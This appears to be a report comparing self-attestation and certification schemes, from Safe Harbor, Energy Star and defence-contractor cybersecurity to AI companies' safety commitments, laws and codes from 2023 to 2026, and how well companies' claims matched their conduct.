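From 2000 to 2015, an American company could receive personal data from the European Union (EU) by declaring that it followed seven privacy principles. The European Commission and the US Department of Commerce had agreed on this scheme, Safe Harbor, and the department kept a public list of members. Companies had to renew their self-certification regularly. They also had to publish a privacy policy, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was supposed to enforce the scheme, could act only against companies that had made a public promise.

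Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked every entry on the Safe Harbor list as it stood on 17 October 2008. Connolly's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) reported 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members. Galexia then tested these members against one principle, which requires a company to offer an independent way of settling complaints, and only 348 (31%) passed.

| Reason for failing a current member | Companies |
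|---|---|
| Privacy policy could not be found | 57 |
| Policy did not mention Safe Harbor | 127 |
| Policy did not name anyone to settle disputes | 279 |
| The named arbitrators were too expensive | 107 |
| Company cited a privacy or complaints programme that had closed or that it did not belong to | 34 |
| Policy available only on request or with a password | 151 |
| Misleading seal or claim of official certification | 6 |

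Some of these tests are stricter than others. One arbitration service charged up to $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and a $950 fee, which would deter almost any consumer, but a company that used it had at least named an arbitration service. If Galexia had passed all 107 companies in that row, the rate would have been at most 41%. The 151 companies with private policies may also include some that had joined only to transfer their own employees' records. But Galexia did not check the other six principles or how companies handled data, so full compliance was probably rarer than 31%.

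Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and more than half had been doing so for over a year. Private accreditation schemes such as TRUSTe had vouched for 36 of them. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than a thousand of the annual reviews it promised, so a third party's seal was not always much more reliable than a company's own claim.

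The authorities had reason to expect this. World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* describes a 2001 study that found low compliance among the first members and no sign of significant oversight by the Department of Commerce. An EU review in 2004 found that fewer than half of the members it examined had policies reflecting all seven principles. The FTC did not bring a case until 2009. It then settled with six more companies in November 2009 and January 2010, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2010). Galexia described the action against these six as minor and told the European Parliament that its own research had partly prompted it.

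Twelve more companies settled in January 2014. *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* points out that the FTC accused them only of claiming a certification they lacked, not of breaking EU law or exposing anyone's data. An official could check for a false claim by looking for the company's name on a list. Europeans cared about whether members kept their promises, which was much harder to find out.

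The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, mainly because of American surveillance, so the judgment is not evidence about self-certification. Both successor schemes kept self-certification, but the Department of Commerce did more checking before it listed a company.

### Energy Star

The Energy Star label marks products that use less energy than the law allows. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers, and for most categories the manufacturers supplied their own figures. A good deal of money depended on these figures because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled or similarly approved products, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for state rebates on efficient appliances.

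The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 fictitious products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports the results.

| | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No independent check required | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

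The approved products included a petrol-driven alarm clock the size of a small generator, which GAO's application described as "surprisingly quiet". Officials said an automated system had found the energy figures plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor won approval in 30 minutes. Officials questioned the figures for a dehumidifier that was claimed to be 20% more efficient than its best rival, but accepted an email from the fake company confirming them.

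The one approval in the top row shows how an independent check can fail. GAO submitted an air cleaner that its maker's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The application form required a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, which GAO left blank. Officials asked whether the product met the safety standard, GAO said it did, and they accepted that. They did ask the designated laboratory about a ventilating fan, and rejected the fan because the laboratory had never tested it.

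GAO measured how easily a dishonest company could get the label. It did not measure how many companies were dishonest or test the checks made after products went on sale. Some of those checks worked. Competitors' complaints led to a dispute over how LG had measured the energy use of its refrigerators, and the government ordered LG to remove the label from some of them. A manufacturer that loses sales to a rival's false figures has good reason to test the rival's refrigerators.

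The government had been planning to require independent tests since December 2009, before GAO published. From 2011, manufacturers could use the label only after a recognised laboratory had tested the product and an independent body had certified it. The certifiers also had to retest a sample of models each year.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity

Companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. For several years the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, wrote this obligation into contracts and largely trusted contractors to meet it.

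The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen either held no relevant information on their own networks or had expired contracts. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them, including basic ones such as weak passwords and a lack of multifactor authentication. Contracting offices had no process for checking compliance before they awarded a contract. A later audit of universities and research firms found similar faults, and the inspector general again blamed contracting officers for not checking. By late 2023 the inspector general had completed five such audits and assisted with five investigations, according to National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps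 When Protecting CUI* (2024).

From late 2020, contractors had to calculate their own scores and file them with the department. The scale runs from 110, for a company that meets every requirement, down to −203. One Massachusetts contractor, MORSECORP, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true figure at −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. This is an extreme example, but the scoring system itself would not have exposed the discrepancy.

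As a remedy, the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. Private assessors would examine most companies that handled the more sensitive information, while the rest would continue to assess themselves. The department did not publish the rule that put CMMC into contracts until September 2025. Subcontractors, too, had to file their self-assessments and affirm "continuous compliance" (Federal Register, 2025). Compulsory outside assessment was to begin in November 2026.

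On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended that second phase and ordered a review. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) cites the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. Byte Back (2026) reports that officials told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. In the meantime the department is relying on self-assessments, with government inspectors checking selected companies.

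There was a real shortage of assessors. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits CMMC's assessors, counted about 2,000 certifications between early 2025 and August 2026. The department had estimated that some 76,600 companies would eventually need one, and certifying them all at that pace would have taken more than fifty years. The pace was rising, and The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, but many companies would have missed the November deadline through no fault of their own.

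The argument about cost is weaker. GovConWire reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost of compliance at up to $600,000 for a business. Much of that must go on security that contractors already owed under their contracts. When The Cyber AB went through certification itself, outside security services, software licences and paperwork were among its largest burdens. A company that finds certification ruinously expensive may not have been doing the security work it claimed to do.

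The Cyber AB's income and influence depend on outside assessment, so its view that self-assessment is "a failed methodology" is predictable. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive. It admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed, and explains that security staff are reluctant to report faults that their managers may see as poor performance. This reluctance can inflate a company's results even if nobody lies.

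By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, over half of them in favour of the pause, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Most presumably came from companies that would have had to pay. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also objected that a certificate describes security on one day, while threats change constantly. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to self-assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the review had produced several short- and medium-term steps. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a firm that sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards outside certification or already had it.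 Some may have expected the requirement to return, or wanted to satisfy the larger contractors they supply.

### The secure-software attestation form

The federal government tried a similar approach with the software it buys. After hackers reached federal agencies through a compromised update to SolarWinds' network software, the White House budget office required suppliers in 2022 to attest to secure development practices. The government's cybersecurity agency published the form in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or someone else authorized to bind the company, had to sign it, and a false statement could be a crime. Suppliers could submit a report from an accredited assessor instead of the form.

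Like a proper supplier's declaration, the form named the products, listed the practices and identified a responsible person. Its weakness was that agencies usually received a signature without evidence. In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to send supporting evidence for the government to verify. President Trump cancelled the order's verification provisions in June, before they had any effect.

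In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, which it considered burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what assurance it wants and may still use the form. The requirement was indeed unproven, since no outside body is known to have checked a substantial number of the signed forms. Because we don't know whether the claims in them were true, the scheme can't count as either a success or a failure of self-attestation.

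### OpenID's published logs

The OpenID Connect standard lets people log in to one website with an account at another, such as Google. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, introduced self-certification in 2015. A developer runs the Foundation's test suite on its own product, fixes any failures, and submits the logs with a signed declaration that the product conforms. The Foundation checks that the submission is complete and publishes it.

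Anyone who doubts a certificate can read the log of messages exchanged in each test and run the same suite for free. This resembles NIST's arrangement for vendor-tested versions of SQL products, except that the evidence is public. The process is also cheap enough for small developers to use.

The standard is unusually well suited to self-certification. Its requirements mostly concern messages between two computers, which a program can check with little interpretation. If two products handle the messages differently, a login may fail, and both sides will notice. Some customers also insist on certificates. Brazil's open-banking rules, for instance, require them of participating banks, which gives those banks a reason to make sure their products pass the tests.

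Nobody seems to have retested a large sample of certified products, so the scheme's good reputation rests partly on the lack of scandals. A pass is also weak evidence of overall security, because a product can follow the protocol correctly and still store its passwords badly.

### POSIX after NIST

POSIX, a standard for how programs use an operating system, comes closest to showing what might have happened to SQL. NIST stopped testing both within six months of each other in 1997, but POSIX testing continued long term at The Open Group, which certifies products under the UNIX trademark. The Open Group included POSIX in its requirements and later ran a separate POSIX programme with the engineers' institute IEEE.

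To certify a product as UNIX, vendors run approved tests and submit the results. To use the trademark, they must also guarantee conformance in a contract and correct faults found later. Apple's Mac operating system gained UNIX certification in 2007, as did many later versions. The Open Group offered database vendors much the same terms in 1998, with less success. This is most likely because buyers already asked for UNIX by name and one organisation controlled that name, while any database vendor could use the letters SQL for free.

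Certified systems still have some of the weaknesses found in NIST's programme, including the "ANSI mode" problem. Apple's documents for recent versions list changes to make to the settings before the tests, including turning off a security feature that nearly all its customers leave on.

Most Linux distributions have never sought certification, and Linux now runs most of the world's servers. Its developers follow POSIX closely in most respects because they want existing programs to work, and anyone can read the code to see where they don't. So certification can't have been essential to reasonable conformance, at least where users can inspect the product and have a strong interest in compatibility.

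### What independent testing costs: encryption

NIST kept one large testing programme, which it has run with the Canadian government since 1995 to validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Vendors pay accredited private laboratories to test their modules, and government staff review the reports before issuing a certificate. Federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive information, so vendors have had a reason to keep paying for three decades.

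In an early survey of 164 modules, NIST reported that testing had found security flaws in 80 and documentation errors in 158. The vendors had volunteered for testing and presumably thought their products were ready. If they had attested for themselves instead, about half, most of them no doubt sincere, would have vouched for flawed products.

The main drawback is delay. In 2023 and 2024, many modules waited more than a year for government review after the laboratory had finished, and a vendor's costs could run to tens of thousands of dollars or more. NIST has been trying to automate part of the work. Its move to a new version of the standard made the problem worse for a time because vendors had to resubmit products for testing under the new rules.

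A certificate also applies to a particular version of the module. When a vendor repairs a security flaw, the repaired version may have no certificate until the laboratory and NIST have reviewed it. An agency then has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one that it is not strictly supposed to use. The rule can therefore discourage prompt repairs.

Validation can also miss faults. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that one of the random number generators in their validated module had passed the required tests but did not work at all in normal use. Apparently no customer had ever tried to use it. The fix was trivial, but changing validated code would have required further approval.

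### Which schemes attract auditors

Schemes are usually investigated for a reason, so the well-documented failures are not a random sample. The Secretary of Defense requested the 2019 audit. A senator asked GAO to test Energy Star after an inspector general and *Consumer Reports* had already criticised it, and Galexia examined Safe Harbor after two unfavourable European reviews. A scheme that works well is less likely to attract attention. For example, European manufacturers self-declare that many ordinary products meet safety rules, and nobody checks most of those declarations. It would be wrong to treat 31%, or nine contractors out of nine, as typical of self-certified claims.

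The selection problem affects some figures more than others. Galexia examined the whole membership list, so its result describes Safe Harbor well, though it may not apply to other schemes. The defence auditors found deficiencies at all nine contractors they examined, but those nine were not chosen at random. If half of all contractors had no deficiencies, a random sample of nine would produce that result only once in 512 tries. The sample would therefore have to be very unrepresentative to be badly misleading, although a contractor could count as deficient for a fairly small lapse.

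The favourable cases have the opposite bias, because few people have looked hard for false claims among OpenID or UNIX certificates, and any that went undetected are counted as true.

### When self-attestation has held up

The better schemes made claims easy for outsiders to check. OpenID developers publish logs that anyone can compare with a free test suite. Safe Harbor members often published nothing useful, and a buyer cannot inspect a defence subcontractor's network. Precise requirements help because they give a supplier less room to interpret them in its own favour, but they are not enough. SP 800-171 explicitly requires multifactor authentication, and contractors still went without it.

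It also matters whether anyone has a motive to check. LG's competitors had one, as does a developer whose users cannot log in through somebody else's faulty product. Europeans whose data was mishandled in America would seldom have known, and they had no commercial stake in finding out. Conformance failures in databases followed a similar pattern, in which missing features were found quickly and rare errors lasted for years.

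Penalties seem to work only when detection is reasonably likely. Defence contractors risked heavy damages for false claims during the same years that auditors kept finding basic faults. The FTC could have acted against Safe Harbor members from the start, but it brought no cases for nearly a decade. The Open Group can withdraw a vendor's right to use its trademark, which is a milder penalty than prosecution but much easier to apply. It also requires vendors to submit test results before they can use the mark.

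Outside certification works best under the same conditions. TRUSTe neglected its reviews, and Energy Star officials accepted an email in place of a laboratory's file number. In both cases the rules required an independent check, but for some time nobody made sure it took place.

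## What AI companies attest to, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, AI companies had hardly any safety standards they could claim to meet. By December 2026, at least ten commitments, laws, codes and standards covered AI safety. Most leave companies to check their own compliance, but they differ a good deal in who writes the requirements, what the public can see and what happens when a company makes a false statement.

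### The White House commitments of July 2023

President Biden announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023, from seven companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more joined that September, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed.

The companies made eight promises, in wording they had worked out with the administration. Among other things, they would test their models before release, partly by having outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"). They would also protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model.

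No one outside the companies was responsible for checking whether they kept their promises, and the promises were too vague to check closely. A company that had paid one outside expert for a week could truthfully say that it used external red-teaming. The text set no penalty for breaking a promise. As under Safe Harbor, the FTC could act on a broken promise, but only after showing that something the company said was untrue.

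### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. International committees wrote it, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. The auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

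The auditors examine a management system, checking whether the organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks, gives named people responsibility and corrects its mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave out any it considers irrelevant if it explains why. Certification doesn't require any model to pass a test, so a certified company could release a model that helps somebody make a weapon, provided it had followed its own procedure for assessing that risk.

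The public usually sees the certificate and its scope, but not the audit report. A company that misleads its auditors risks losing its certificate, but one that merely mentions the standard takes no such risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to AI risk as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001. For information security, the company claims certification to a different standard, ISO 27001. "Informed by" is a far weaker claim than certification and almost impossible to refute, rather like IBM's "consistent with" for Core SQL.

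### Seoul and the safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state at what point a model's risks became intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

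On paper, this was much more demanding than the 2023 promises. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments hosting the summit could not approve or reject them. Companies could also withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. It notes that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting duties, so a document a company wrote for itself can acquire legal force. The Seoul commitments themselves set no penalty, and companies reported their own progress. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it was fulfilling its promises, crediting its "rigorous internal processes",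 among other things.

A database vendor such as Oracle could misjudge its conformance to SQL, but it could not rewrite the standard on its own. An AI company can revise its safety framework whenever it likes, sometimes for good reasons. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

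A company's own criteria can still produce an unwelcome result. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. That finding obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, so the company had some commercial reason to avoid it. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided which safeguards would be enough.

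### The EU AI Act's internal-control route

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, among them choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. For most of these uses, the supplier assesses its own system, by a procedure called internal control. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would go through these steps:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
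2. It examines its technical documentation and decides whether the software complies with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.
3. It checks that the way it designed the software, and the way it monitors the software after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

No outside body takes part before the product goes on sale. But suppliers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use an outside assessor if they have not fully applied the official European standards. European standards bodies are still writing many of those standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements an engineer can test.

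This is a supplier's declaration much as ISO/IEC define it, backed by fines. The supplier must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. It can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading an authority, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaking its main obligations. The public sees only the database entry. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most of these uses.

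### The EU code of practice

General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate part of the Act. Its requirements are brief, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the AI companies. The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

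The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators. The public may get only summaries. OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

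The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. None of the voluntary agreements gives an outside body comparable powers. The process still begins with the company's own report, and how much the AI Office checks will depend on its staff and priorities. Safe Harbor's enforcer took nine years to bring its first case.

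### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

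The legislature specified which topics the framework must cover and left the substance to the developer. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

SB 53 does make it illegal for a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be at least fifteen times as much. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A similar exemption would presumably have covered most of the nonconformities in NIST's old lists, since vendors had little reason to lie about details such as semicolons.

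Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. This office could become an outside check that California lacks, although the act does not require it to test models.

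### One clause and the evidence for it

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code. Its central promise is, in effect, that if the risk remaining after safeguards "exceeds acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without adding measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". NIST's test writers would have divided a sentence like this into assertions and looked for a way to check each one.

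| Assertion | Evidence that OpenAI met it | Evidence that it did not | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assessed the risk before deployment | Test results and a written justification dated before release | No justification, or one dated afterwards | OpenAI; in Europe, partly the AI Office |
| The remaining risk was acceptable | Scores below limits that OpenAI had fixed in advance | Scores above those limits, with no good reason for discounting them | OpenAI |
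| If it was not, OpenAI added safeguards | Records of new safeguards working at launch | A launch with nothing changed | OpenAI; outsiders can probe some safeguards |
| The added safeguards were sufficient | A failure rate below a limit fixed in advance | A failure rate above it | Possibly nobody, since the framework gives no such limit |

An auditor with access to the files could quickly check the dates, but would find it much harder to judge whether the risk was acceptable. Suppose OpenAI had decided that solving 60% of a set of hacking problems would point to Tier 3, its highest level of cyber risk, and a new model solved 64%. The framework allows OpenAI to weigh other evidence, including doubts about the test, and reach a "holistic judgment" that the model belongs in Tier 2. The auditor would have reason to ask questions but would not have found a breach. OpenAI can also use this discretion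 to be more cautious, and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

Proving a breach would probably require a document in which OpenAI's decision-makers concluded that the risk was unacceptable, followed by a release with no new safeguards. A warning from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group might not be enough, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets its leadership reject the group's recommendations. Even a disaster would not prove a breach, since OpenAI might have wrongly judged the risk acceptable. Everyone knew the right answers to NIST's tests beforehand, but here the company holds the expected answer, if there is one, and may revise it after seeing the result.

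This flexibility limits what SB 53 can do. The attorney general can penalise a false statement about compliance, but it is hard to make a false statement about a promise this flexible. Developers also have some incentive to write flexible promises, because precise ones are easier to break. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the older *Preparedness Framework* for practices that may go beyond the law. A false claim to have followed the older document might therefore fall outside the rule about frameworks, though it could still count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

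Other promises in the same document are easy to check. OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons, and anyone who saves dated copies can see whether it does. It promises less about outside scrutiny, saying only that it "may solicit" the views of external experts. OpenAI carries out its own yearly assessment of the framework, and two boards within the OpenAI group receive the material updates.

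OpenAI illustrates severe harm with an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An independent reviewer might have queried this small discrepancy, but it may make no practical difference because OpenAI's wording allows for other kinds of harm.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

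- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

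The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the government would do about such a failure.

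The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, states that by 31 December each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

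The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, which is probably harmless because an audit takes time to prepare. The more important concerns are that the companies will write the standards themselves, separately or together, and that each auditor reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the findings to be published. If the auditors are truly independent and see enough evidence, the accord could still produce the first regular third-party audits of all six companies. If a company controls what its auditor examines and concludes, the result is closer to what ISO/IEC would call a first-party assessment by a hired consultant.

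### Safety cases and the Paris Call

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. A nuclear operator typically has to convince a regulator that can refuse permission. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing a framework for them.

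OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, with safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release, and OpenAI publishes results in a "system card". Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if people disagree, the advisory group decides. OpenAI thus both writes the argument and judges whether it is good enough. A written argument is still better than a bare assurance, because a later auditor can look for the weak step in it.

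The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, commits its signatories to much less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide against outside testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

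### From self-attestation to certification

The table is ordered roughly from pure self-attestation to certification. The White House accord is the hardest to place because its position depends on auditors the companies have until the end of December to hire. ISO/IEC 42001 comes last because it is the only one that leads to a certificate, although outsiders can probably learn more about the models themselves through the EU code.

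| Instrument | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | Cost of a false statement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies and government | The company | None set | Pure self-attestation |
| Seoul commitments and safety frameworks, 2024 | Each company, within an agreed outline | The company | None set | Pure self-attestation |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments and companies | The company; outside testers "where appropriate" | None set | Self-attestation with optional external testing |
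| OpenAI's safety cases, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI; outside testers for its most capable models | None set | Self-attestation with internal review and some external testing |
| SB 53, in force 2026 | Each company, on topics set by law | The company; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | Self-attestation with a legal penalty |
| RAISE Act, due 2027 | Each company, on topics set by law | The company, overseen by a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Self-attestation with a legal penalty and some oversight |
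| EU internal control, postponed | Law and European standards bodies | The supplier; authorities can inspect later | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading authorities | Formal supplier's declaration |
| White House accord, 2026 | The companies | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | None set | Self-attestation, with third-party audit promised |
| EU code of practice, enforceable since 2026 | Independent experts; each company sets its own risk limits | The company and outside evaluators; the AI Office can investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Self-attestation with external testing and a regulator |
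| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | International committees | Independent certification body | Loss of the certificate | Certification of a management system, not of a model |

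## How AI companies' claims have compared with their conduct

Most comparisons of AI companies' promises with their conduct rely on documents the companies chose to publish. A few outside bodies have tested models themselves or read internal files, and their findings reveal more but cover fewer companies.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators and searched for company documents published up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The team settled the rest by discussion.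 Scores assigned by coin toss would agree half the time, so the promises evidently left a good deal of room for interpretation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on that one is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero on the others. Because Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, a company could raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else it did.

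| Promise | Companies credited | Likely meaning of a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | No company scored zero |
| Offer rewards to outsiders who report flaws | Eight scored zero on the whole commitment | Probably not done, since a secret reward attracts nobody |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Unclear, since companies have good reason to hide their security measures |
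| Share information with government | 2 of 16 | Unclear, since the information is confidential by nature |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible. The commitment has three indicators and no company met more than two, so the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 21%.

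A score of 1 can also be misleading. Fourteen companies scored 1 for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

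In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The companies could describe unpublished work, but the magazine had to rely largely on their answers. It found progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing. These findings broadly match the later scores.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer evidence and more kinds of conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

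| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

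The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest grades. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also raises a company's grade directly, because the institute counts participation as an indicator and gives the answers to the experts as evidence, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

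The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot trace how the published evidence led to a particular grade.

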